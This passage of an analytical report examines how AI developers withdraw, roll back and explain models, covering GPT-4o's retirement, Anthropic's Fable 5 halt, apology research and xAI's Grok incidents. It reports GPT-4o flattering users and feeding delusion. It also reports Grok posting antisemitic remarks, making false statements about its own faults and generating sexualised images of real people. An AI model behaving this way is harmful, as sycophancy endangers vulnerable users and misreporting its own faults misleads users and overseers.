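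But silence also carries legal risks. Courts in many US states recognise a duty to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale, particularly when the seller can identify the people at risk and reach them. A chatbot company with its users' email addresses meets both conditions better than most sellers. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, though a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the companion service Character.AI go ahead in 2025. OpenAI's brevity also did not protect it in the Lines lawsuit over GPT-4o.

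Liability is a weaker excuse for withholding facts from regulators. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. Companies have more reason to worry about federal reporting, because Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force. A developer that reports an incident to the Force is therefore reporting to the head of an agency that may investigate it. The Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news summary by the software company Emergent. If agencies agree, developers should be more willing to report to the federal government, but they would have no more reason to notify their users, who could still sue.

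## What do users who depend on a model need to be told?

Users bear much of the disruption when a developer withdraws a model, whether or not any law entitles them to an explanation. One user may be a company that built its software around the model, and another may be a person who talked to it every evening for a year. Both need to know whether the model is coming back and what they can do in the meantime, though a list of technical substitutes is little help to someone who feels bereaved.

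### What breaks in a business

Software that depends on a withdrawn model stops working unless it was built to switch to another one. Switching keeps the service running, but the results may change. Companies refine their instructions by trial and error for one model, and another may lay out its answers differently, refuse other requests or make different mistakes. Suppose an insurer uses a model to summarise 1,000 claims a day, and staff have to correct 2% of the summaries. If the substitute gets 6% wrong, staff have 60 summaries a day to correct instead of 20, and they may miss some unless somebody tells them that the model has changed.

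ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a loss of this kind in June 2026. The writer's programming workflow was progressing well on Fable 5, and Anthropic's older Opus models were much less accurate at the same work. For critical tasks, the article recommends a router, which is software that passes each request to whichever model is available. A router can't help if only one model is good enough or if several become unavailable at once, so the writer also suggests running models on local machines.

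Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the halt also left companies less time to strengthen their systems before attackers made full use of AI.

Shah (2026), in *Ship It, Then Apologize*, argues that the pattern repeats because developers gain from releasing a model first, while customers bear most of the disruption if it is later withdrawn. Shah, an information scientist, wants slower, staged releases and products designed so that switching them off "doesn't strand the people depending on it". The argument fits Tay and the flattering version of GPT-4o better than Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew on a government order. A staged release would have disrupted fewer people in June, but it would also have kept a useful model from customers who wanted it. Shah's point about design applies whatever the reason for a withdrawal. A developer can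 name a fallback model at launch and encourage customers to test it, so that in an emergency it only has to tell them to switch.

### What fixed version names can and can't do

A business that locks in a specific snapshot of a model avoids changes when the developer points the model's general name to a different version, but it can still lose access if the developer withdraws the model. If the developer responds to a fault by pointing the general name back to an earlier version but leaves the faulty snapshot running, customers who locked in that snapshot will still have the fault, so the notice should list the affected snapshots.

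Developers don't always provide a fixed snapshot of the version people use. Wu (2026) traces what happened with GPT-4o in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In March 2025, OpenAI offered API customers the version ChatGPT was then running under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest". The model behind that name could change, but OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. It removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026. By August, the newest snapshot of GPT-4o was still from November 2024, so customers who preferred the later version had no equivalent snapshot to use.

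### What Anthropic told Fable 5's customers

Anthropic's first notice, on 12 June, was clear about which models had gone but gave customers little else to plan with.

| What customers needed to know | What Anthropic wrote on 12 June | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Both models were going offline for all customers, and its other models were unaffected | Whether customers of cloud companies had to do anything |
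| Substitute | Nothing | The closest model still running, and the work it does less well |
| Duration | It would restore access "as soon as possible" | That it had no date, and when it would next report |
| Refunds | Nothing | Who could claim, how and by when |
| Data | It required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, to study jailbreaks | Whether that limit still applied to the data it held |

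Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* reports that Anthropic later offered customers who had upgraded after 9 June a refund for the unused part of their subscription if they cancelled before 20 June. Customers had to choose between the refund and the model before anyone knew when it would return, which it did on 1 July. Anthropic could have kept the offer open until it had a return date. Customers who had subscribed through an iPhone needed separate instructions for requesting a refund from Apple, because Anthropic can't refund App Store purchases.

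Customers again had trouble planning when the model came back. Anthropic announced on 30 June that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limits on Fable 5 until 7 July and would then have to buy credits. It later extended the date to 19 July, its second extension in a week, and The Free Press Journal reported growing frustration with short, last-minute renewals. Each extension saved subscribers money, but a business deciding whether to rebuild around Fable 5 knew the terms of access only a few days in advance.

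The scope of a withdrawal is harder to state when several companies sell the same model. On 14 February 2026, the day after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether a related retirement would also affect Microsoft's cloud service (*Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). Patel needed to switch "before my prod [live system] goes down". The accepted answer came two days later.

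GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025) shows that a company can prevent this confusion with a brief message. GitHub listed the parts of its programming assistant that had lost GPT-4o, noted that code completion still used it, and named GPT-4.1 as the replacement. It had announced the change three months earlier. The one doubtful claim was that GPT-4.1 was better "for all users", which GitHub couldn't have known.

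### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

People who are attached to a model lose something that no listed replacement can supply. The best-documented case began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) covers the first days, and Wu covers the months after.

- **7 August 2025.** OpenAI launches GPT-5 and starts removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, with no notice period. Old conversations reopen in GPT-5.
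- **8 August.** After protests, Sam Altman says that subscribers to the Plus plan will get GPT-4o back.
- **12 August.** GPT-4o is available to all paying users. Altman promises "plenty of notice" before any future removal.
- **27 September.** Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user has chosen.
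- **29 January 2026.** OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- **13 February.** It does so. Business and education customers keep the model inside their custom chatbots until 3 April.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, which is hard to call plenty. In an August 2025 interview carried by techyes, Turley promised a warning "just like we do in the API", where generally available models get at least six months' notice. Companies got seven weeks longer than individuals for their custom chatbots, though an individual may have depended on the model just as much.

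In its January notice, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The same share of the 700 million weekly users that Willison cites would be 700,000. Most users couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for those who paid, so the share among people who had the choice must have been higher.

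OpenAI said in its January notice of GPT-4o's retirement that there were no changes in the API "at this time". Some users might have planned to keep using the model there, but OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API four days after the retirement. Although VentureBeat had already reported that API access was scheduled to end, the notice should have mentioned it too, since its readers were the people most likely to look for another way to reach the model.

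*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. Some suspected that OpenAI had chosen to retire the model on the eve of Valentine's Day to mock them. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* reports that the date came from an earlier retirement schedule, a coincidence that OpenAI could have explained in one line.

### What users said they had lost

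In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X tagged #keep4o, from 381 accounts, between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another, who had used GPT-4o as a creative partner, called its removal without notice a huge blow to business.

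Lai then searched the posts for words about losing a choice. Of the posts with such words, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced", 52% did. Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. The group of 31 posts is very small, and the study can't establish that the lack of choice caused the protest, since angry people may use both sorts of words. But the pattern suggests that leaving people an option would reduce complaints about fairness more than it would reduce grief.

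Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to disclose and explain major changes, answer users or take responsibility for its decisions. Another 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, 12% wanted fairer transitions, and only 1% wanted compensation or a similar remedy. These percentages are provisional because Wu has not finished checking how reliably the model coded the posts and has published no such checks for the demands. The posts also come from campaigners, who posted about ten times each on average, and people who only wanted their money back had little reason to use the hashtag.

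Posting peaked around the February 2026 retirement, which users had known about for two weeks, rather than in August 2025, when they'd had no warning. Notice evidently didn't prevent protest. It gave people time to organise, and they knew protest had worked once before. Developers should give notice so that people can prepare, but shouldn't expect it to reduce protest.

### Replika and Soulmate

A developer can cause grief without withdrawing a model. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, which many users had made part of a relationship with their chatbot. The app and the chatbots' names stayed the same. Lai summarises a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues, who found that users treated the sudden change as if their companion had died and felt betrayed by the company. A developer might classify such a change as a feature pause or a patch and write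 a notice about a function, while its users may feel that they have lost someone they knew.

Other research helps explain why a quick substitute doesn't work. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users, in which relationships generally formed gradually, through repeated conversations. Jaime Banks studied people who lost their companions when another app, Soulmate, shut down. Lai recounts that some tried to recreate the character on a different service, while those who thought of it as bound to the app mourned a death. An export tool would help people who believe their companion can move, but it would do much less for someone like Rui's owner, who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o.

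These studies describe people who were already attached and willing to talk about it. They can't show how many users grieve when a model changes, or for how long.

### When there is no time to prepare anyone

Replika's change and both removals of GPT-4o were company decisions, and OpenAI could have announced the removals weeks ahead. In an emergency, the developer can't give that notice, so users have no time to save conversations, try another model or arrange other support beforehand. The message they receive that day has to help with all three at once.

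ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 is a useful guide, because users had as little warning as they would in an emergency. In one post that Lai quotes, a user addressed a chatbot called Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Platformer wrote in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that the lack of warning or recourse had made the change more painful. OpenAI's release notes explained that old conversations would open in GPT-5, but few people read release notes before talking to a companion. Altman later said that ChatGPT would show which model was answering.

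In an emergency, the developer should tell users in the conversation itself, before the substitute's first reply, that a different model is answering. It should also tell them whether their old conversations and saved memories are safe, how to download them, and whether the original model might return. If the developer doesn't know whether the model will return, it should say so, because a comforting guess may keep people waiting for a model that never comes back. A link to crisis support would be sensible too. The developer could show it to everyone who used the model, since picking out the people who seem attached would mean searching private conversations when trust is already low.

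Tone matters more than usual when users depend on a model. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff posted that he hoped the model "dies soon". About 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's study objected to the stigmatising of GPT-4o's users or of relationships with AI. A company can avoid joking about a model's death even if it doesn't agree that a chatbot can be a friend.

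### When people miss the trait that did the harm

OpenAI had safety reasons to replace GPT-4o. In a post shortly before the August removal, which Willison quotes, it acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". By February 2026 the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). Yet many people wanted the model back because it affirmed them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem.

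That warning deserves some weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring what users report. Someone may value GPT-4o because it encouraged a delusion or because it responded patiently during a bad winter, and a short post may not make clear which. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, thought that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal decisions, but that people who already rely on it for advice could be hurt if that help vanished without warning.

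In its January notice, OpenAI wrote about warmth, customisation and low usage, but did not mention delusion, dependency or the lawsuits. Low usage may well have been its main reason for retiring GPT-4o. But a reader would conclude that the model was merely old, and someone who had acted on the model's encouragement would see no reason to reconsider. OpenAI had also sent a mixed message in August, when it brought the model back for paying subscribers. If it thought the model too risky for vulnerable people, a subscription fee was a poor way to protect them, and if it thought the risk acceptable, it had little excuse for having removed the model overnight.

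A better notice would name the harmful behaviour without judging the users' character. A developer could write, "This model sometimes encouraged people to act on beliefs that were false or dangerous. Many of you valued its warmth, and there was nothing wrong with wanting that." The developer should promise to keep the warmth only if it has evidence that it can do so without the harmful behaviour. OpenAI believed that its newer models had achieved this, but the users Fortune described found GPT-5.2 colder and partly blamed its added safeguards.

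The timing of a withdrawal is harder to settle, because two more weeks with a dangerous model would give people time to say goodbye but also prolong their exposure to it. If the danger is serious, the developer should stop the model from replying at once but still let users read and download all their old conversations.

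## Do apologies and explanations restore trust?

People may know exactly what changed after an intervention and still not want to rely on the developer again. Developers usually respond by apologising, explaining or promising to do better, and psychologists have tested all three. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, a review of this research, counts any rise in trust from its level just after the failure as repair, but only a return to its level before the failure as complete repair. Words alone usually repair trust partially.

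### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

An apology lowers trust by admitting guilt and raises it by signalling change. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, argued that which effect is stronger depends on the kind of failure. Competent accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to learn from it is believable. But people assume that only a dishonest accountant would falsify a tax return, so trust is hard to regain after even one admitted fraud. The researchers therefore expected apologies to work better after failures of competence, and denials after failures of integrity.

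Two hundred students watched a filmed job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. In some versions she had not known the tax rules, and in others she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. The expected pattern was clear in ratings of her integrity (β = .44, where 0 means no effect), much weaker in students' willingness to hire her (.20) or give her responsibilities (.14), and absent in ratings of her competence.

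In a second experiment with 444 students, an official ruling then showed whether the applicant was guilty. Students generally trusted a guilty applicant more if she had apologised. But when the offence was deliberate, a guilty applicant who had lied scored almost as well on most measures as one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues called this irrational and suggested that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. A separate pilot study suggests that neither response restored trust to its level before the accusation.

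Denial can also work for companies. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) describes an experiment in which 282 students at a Swedish university read news stories about a fictional energy company accused of bribing officials. When the evidence was weak, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. When the evidence included hidden-camera footage of a bribe, the scores were 3.16 and 2.43. But the footage removed denial's advantage on one important measure, students' willingness to rely on the company.

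Those students answered within minutes and never learned how the case ended, whereas leaks, lawsuits and former employees can contradict a developer's denial for years. The researchers themselves say that companies should never lie and that the results are not advice.

A developer that has just rolled back a model also can't plausibly deny that something went wrong. It can only deny a bad motive, as Google did over Gemini in 2024 while apologising for poor tuning. The experiments favour apologising for incompetence while denying bad intent, but the researchers told participants whether they were judging a failure of competence or of integrity. Google's critics decided that for themselves, and many saw a failure of integrity.

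Refusing to comment seems to be a poor choice after either kind of failure. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, that silence neither removes the suspicion of guilt, as a denial can, nor signals improvement, as an apology does. A developer that says it doesn't yet know the cause isn't refusing to comment, because it is answering the question as far as it can.

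### Matching the response to the blame

Public relations researchers more often use W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory. According to the theory, the more the public holds a company responsible for a crisis, the more responsibility the company should publicly accept.

| Type of crisis | Blame the public assigns | Recommended response | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
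| Victim: outsiders or events harmed the company too | Little | Information and sympathy, or denial if a rumour is false | Tay, as Microsoft described it |
| Accidental: the company did not intend the harm and had limited control | Some | An excuse or a justification | The server faults that degraded Claude in 2025 |
| Preventable: the company knowingly took a risk or broke rules | A great deal | An apology and compensation | OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o despite testers' doubts |

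A company with a bad reputation or a history of similar crises should respond as if the crisis were more serious than its type suggests. Coombs puts telling people how to protect themselves ahead of protecting the company's reputation in every type of crisis.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight. The GPT-4o crisis looked accidental in OpenAI's first post and preventable in its second. A company that uses the table to choose its response therefore has a reason to describe the crisis as the mildest type it can defend.

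*Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsibility people assigned to a company, the worse they thought of it, with a fairly strong correlation of −.54. Matching the response to the level of blame had a correlation of only .23 with reputation. Squaring these correlations shows that blame accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation and matching the response for about 5%. So the theory is largely right that blame matters, but choosing the recommended response makes a modest difference. The correlation between blame and reputation may be somewhat inflated, because people who already dislike a company are likely to blame it more.

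The .23 is also an average over quite different messages. *Crisis response strategy manipulation*, a review with its own experiments, found that researchers had rarely checked whether the "apology" or "scapegoating" they tested fitted the theory's definition. An apology in one study may include an offer of compensation that is missing from an apology in another.

Evidence from real companies broadly agrees with the theory. *Navigating through crisis* (Chen, Yang and Han, 2024) examined 242 crises at Chinese listed companies between 2015 and 2021. Apologies worked better when the company was mainly responsible, while shifting the blame did not help and could make serious crises worse. Correcting the problem and playing it down both restored reputations, which gives companies less reason to be candid.

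What developers claim about a system before it fails also affects how much they are blamed afterward. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people blame companies more for an AI failure when the companies have overstated what their systems can do.

### Experiments with AI failures

Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, tested the theory on a fictional company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. Choi argues that such failures differ from ordinary technical faults because a system can run as designed and still treat people unfairly. Each of 532 American participants read one response, in which the company denied ever using the tool to assess candidates, excused itself by saying it had not meant to discriminate, or apologised and promised a solution. Some versions added brief, general language about people's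 feelings, while others added strong concern for those affected and a plan to prevent a repeat.

| Average reputation afterwards, out of 7 | Response alone | Some concern | Strong concern and a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Excuse | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 |

Without an expression of concern and a plan, the apology did not do significantly better than the denial. Adding both helped the apology a great deal but did not help the denial. Because Choi added them together, the experiment can't show which mattered more to readers.

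Overall, the company that apologised ended with a better reputation than it had before the scandal, up from 4.02 to 5.02. The study's design probably explains the rise. Participants had first rated the company only a few minutes earlier, from a short description of a company they didn't know, so they had little trust to lose. The result is not good evidence that a developer can improve its reputation by releasing a biased model and apologising well.

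Blaming users is also less damaging when a company shows concern for them. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) told 586 Americans about an airline's faulty chatbot. A news story blamed the customers, the airline, the developer or the chatbot, and the airline blamed its customers for misusing the chatbot. When the airline also expressed sympathy, its reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the story had blamed. Without sympathy, the average was 3.96 when the story had also blamed customers and 3.46 when it had not. The airline never apologised in the study, so the results show only that sympathy makes blame-shifting less harmful, not whether Microsoft was wise to accuse Tay's users and apologise in the same post.

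*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) studied apologies made by chatbots themselves. 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, then chose between two apologies. They generally preferred an apology that explained the error to a bare "I'm sorry" or a sympathetic one, but favoured sympathy when the chatbot had made a sexist career suggestion. They had no clear preference when it had invented a citation, perhaps because the explanation was that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is true of every answer it gives.

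The researchers measured which apology people liked, not whether they trusted the chatbot again, and the chatbot went on to correct its mistake in every conversation. They also left out flattery, because they studied only errors that users could plausibly notice and repair. The results are therefore little evidence about an episode like GPT-4o's, in which some users enjoyed the flattery.

The style of a statement sometimes makes no measurable difference. The University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* reports that participants responded alike to an informational release, an apology and a sympathetic message about a crisis that did not involve AI. They found the releases more credible when they thought a person had written them, so AI companies should probably not have a model draft their apologies.

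### What works better than an apology

Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) had 297 participants judge 16 short stories in which a high-status person harmed somebody through prejudice. Apologising and making amends each improved people's view of the response, but making amends improved it more. In some cases an apology added nothing once the person had made amends. The stories were about individuals, so they are only loosely comparable to a company's situation, but the results suggest that a refund or help correcting faulty work may do more than a carefully worded apology.

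Research on robots supports the same idea. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites a study in which a robot that showed it had improved ended up more trusted than it had been at the start. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to publish tests of the old and new versions on the fault that caused the rollback, and let outsiders repeat them.

Promises are a riskier way to restore trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes a study in which trust in a robot dropped more sharply after it broke a promise than after it had used simpler forms of repair. Google took this risk needlessly in February 2024 when it promised that Gemini's pictures of people would return soon. A promise to publish test results by a certain date is safer because the developer can control whether it meets the deadline.

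Researchers disagree on whether a robot should accept the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes experiments in which apologies that accepted fault worked well, while *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation study in which blaming outside causes worked best. An honest developer has to name the actual cause, so it can't use these experiments to choose between accepting fault and blaming something else.

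### From laboratory participants to regular users

Nearly all of these participants judged a stranger. Someone who has used ChatGPT daily for two years has seen thousands of its answers, so one well-written post should change their mind less. If Kim and colleagues are right that people give more weight to good performances when judging competence, regular users may quickly forgive a technical fault in an otherwise useful model. But they have no comparable evidence about the company's honesty, because they rarely see its decisions.

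The experiments also measure what people say they would do. A programmer may rate a developer 2 out of 7 for integrity but keep paying because the alternatives are worse, so continued use isn't evidence that an apology has worked.

All of them also assume that the audience disapproves of the original failure. Many GPT-4o users objected to losing the model, not to its flattery. An apology for the flattery would not have addressed their complaint and might have offended them. The developer has to justify the intervention itself to these users.

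### Why investors may punish an early recall

A developer's managers also answer to investors, who may react differently from users. In a 2009 study of American consumer goods recalls between 1996 and 2007, Chen, Ganesan and Liu reported that companies that recalled products proactively lost more market value than those that responded passively. They attributed this to investors taking a proactive recall as a sign that the company expects large losses.

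This can happen even if investors have nothing against honesty. Suppose developers find 100 faults, of which 20 are serious. They announce 16 of the serious ones, which would probably come out anyway, and 16 of the 80 minor ones. Half of the announced faults are then serious, although only a fifth of all faults are. An investor who sees an announcement is right to be alarmed, and a developer with a minor fault has a reason to fix it silently. If every developer had to announce every fault, only one in five announced faults would be serious, so an announcement would be much less alarming. This is an argument for common reporting rules even if they don't make anyone more virtuous.

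The evidence on recalls is mixed. A 2017 study of American car recalls by Eilert and colleagues found that share prices fell more when manufacturers delayed a recall. The two results may be compatible. US regulators publish their investigations of possible car defects, so investors often know about the fault already, and a slow recall mainly shows them that the manufacturer is reluctant to act.

Both studies concern physical goods, which are expensive to collect and repair. A rollback costs a developer far less per customer, so investors have less reason to expect large losses, though they might still worry about lawsuits or lost subscribers. Microsoft and Google are so large that one model's rollback may barely affect their share price, but a company that earns nearly all its money from a few models is more exposed. Its board should decide before an emergency to disclose promptly, even though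 doing so may be costly in the first week.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Psychologists who study procedural justice examine what makes people see a decision as legitimate. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted.

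Giving reasons is the best-supported approach. *To justify or excuse?*, which combined 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly improved people's sense of fairness and their reactions to a decision, especially when the outcome was bad for them. Excuses, which point to circumstances outside the decision-maker's control, worked better than justifications, which accept responsibility and defend the choice. Anthropic had a true excuse in June 2026 because the government had ordered it to act. OpenAI had to justify removing GPT-4o, and giving a false excuse would have been worse, even if the justification was unpopular.

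Letting people give their views also helps, even after a decision has been made. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students work goals. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter announced the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards thought the process less fair than those who spoke first did, but fairer than those who never spoke did. Developers can rarely consult anyone before an emergency withdrawal, but this is evidence that hearing people's views afterwards is still worthwhile.

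Fair treatment is harder to deliver in practice than in a laboratory. In an Australian trial, police officers stopping drivers for breath tests followed a script that explained the stop and invited comments, and drivers' opinions of the officers improved. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers' trust in the officers fell slightly. A developer that recites reasons and opens a feedback form nobody reads may also lose some trust.

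### Four tests for an emergency withdrawal

These findings, together with ordinary arguments about the use of power, suggest four tests that an affected person could apply to a withdrawal.

| Test | What to ask | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who made the decision, and what law or contract allowed it? | Argument |
| Reasons | What danger led to it, and how strong is the evidence? | Evidence, from many studies of explanations |
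| Proportion | Would a milder step have worked, and did similar models get similar treatment? | Mostly argument, though people do care about consistent treatment |
| End or review | When will the withdrawal end, or who will reconsider it and hear objections? | Evidence for a hearing afterwards, argument for a date |

Authority matters because people can't challenge a decision without knowing who made it. Proportion matters because a withdrawal harms people who were using the model safely, and a patch or restriction might have spared them. A review date prevents an emergency measure from becoming permanent just because nobody looks at it again. These arguments are reasonable without experimental evidence, but no experiment shows that chatbot users will more readily accept a withdrawal that passes all four tests.

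The order against Fable 5 did badly on these tests when it was issued. Its legal basis was untested, officials gave only a general reason and published no evidence for it, and the order singled out one developer and set no review date. Officials may have had secret evidence that would have justified the reason and the scope, but they could have announced a review date without revealing it.

Microsoft handled its 2023 restriction of Bing better. The company clearly had authority over its own preview, gave a reason that users could check against their own long conversations, and revised the limit within a week. Its response was weakest on proportion, because it never justified setting the first limit so low.

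## Do repeated interventions wear out trust?

Most people who judged Bing's restriction or the Fable 5 order were judging a single event. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, saw at least six interventions between February 2025 and July 2026. Grok has its own app, but it also replies publicly on Musk's social network X whenever someone tags it, so its failures are unusually visible. xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, gave a different explanation for nearly every intervention.

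### February and May 2025

In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X saw in its displayed reasoning that it had been instructed to ignore any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and wrote that the company had removed it once users pointed it out. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that he also denied Musk was involved.

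Babuschkin explained the change quickly and admitted that it was wrong. But if one new employee could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone, the main fault was in xAI's controls, and the person's previous employer was irrelevant. Users had caught the problem because they could see xAI's system prompts. In a post he later deleted, which Willison (2026) reprints, Babuschkin wrote that xAI left the prompts unprotected because users should be able to see them.

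On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI announced the next day that someone, whom it didn't name, had modified the prompt without authorisation. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values". Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes that the change was made at 3:15am Pacific Time, which led many people to suspect Musk, though nobody has shown that he did it.

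xAI made three promises this time. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI already had a review process, which the person had got around. The new promises were better than February's explanation because outsiders could check at least one of them. They also gave critics something to hold against xAI eight weeks later.

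### July 2025

- **4 July 2025.** Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend xAI adds published instructions to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims.
- **7 July, about 11pm Pacific Time.** xAI changes some of the code behind Grok's replies on X.
- **8 July.** Grok posts antisemitic remarks, praises Hitler and adopts the name "MechaHitler". xAI switches off its replies about 16 hours after the change.
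- **9 July.** Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI releases a new model, Grok 4, as planned.
- **11 July, late at night.** xAI apologises and publishes a technical explanation.
- **12 July.** Musk writes that there is "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".
- **15 July.** xAI announces two more faults, this time in Grok 4, and patches them.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of 11 July. The code change had brought back a set of old instructions. xAI removed lines one at a time to find which had caused the behavior, and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, one told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and one told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Together they led Grok to continue a thread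 in the tone it had begun with, even when that tone was hateful.

This was by far xAI's best explanation. It apologised plainly, gave the time of the change and described a test that led to the cause. It also exposed the weakness of xAI's remedies from May. Willison found that the first of those lines had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published on GitHub. Before the explanation came out, people had compared the published versions, noticed that xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line, and reasonably concluded, as Willison did, that this line was to blame. The incomplete record had misled outsiders, and Willison urged xAI to have the public copy update automatically instead of by hand.

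The monitoring team also responded slowly. xAI wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. The problem had started at 11pm the night before and lasted sixteen hours, until 3pm. If xAI meant morning in California, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after xAI knew. xAI could have paused the feature before finding the cause.

Musk's two posts made the official explanation harder to believe. On 9 July he blamed manipulation by users, and on 12 July, hours after xAI had blamed old instructions, he blamed the training data. In the second post, which Maginative prints, he also wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt. The three causes are compatible, since a badly trained model with bad instructions would be easy to provoke, but removing a few lines of instructions fixes only one of them.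 Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because prompt changes don't make other companies' models praise Nazis.

xAI also kept changing Grok's politics on purpose. The Decoder summarises tests in which the New York Times put the same questions to Grok under different instructions. By 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them. A reader who knows this has trouble telling an accident from a deliberate change that went further than intended.

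xAI's notice of 15 July was short and good. It described two faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's failure, and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it searched for Musk's opinions. xAI changed the prompt and linked to the new wording so that anyone could read it. But the first fault was a direct result of the earlier failure.

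Grok's own posts added to the confusion. On the evening of 8 July, replies from its account called the antisemitic posts an error "from an earlier model iteration" and described steps xAI was taking. A chatbot can generate false statements about its own faults, yet xAI later published its apology on the same account.

### Sexualised images, from January 2026

In late December 2025 xAI let X users edit pictures with Grok. Anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to undress the person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it roughly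 a fifth too high or too low.

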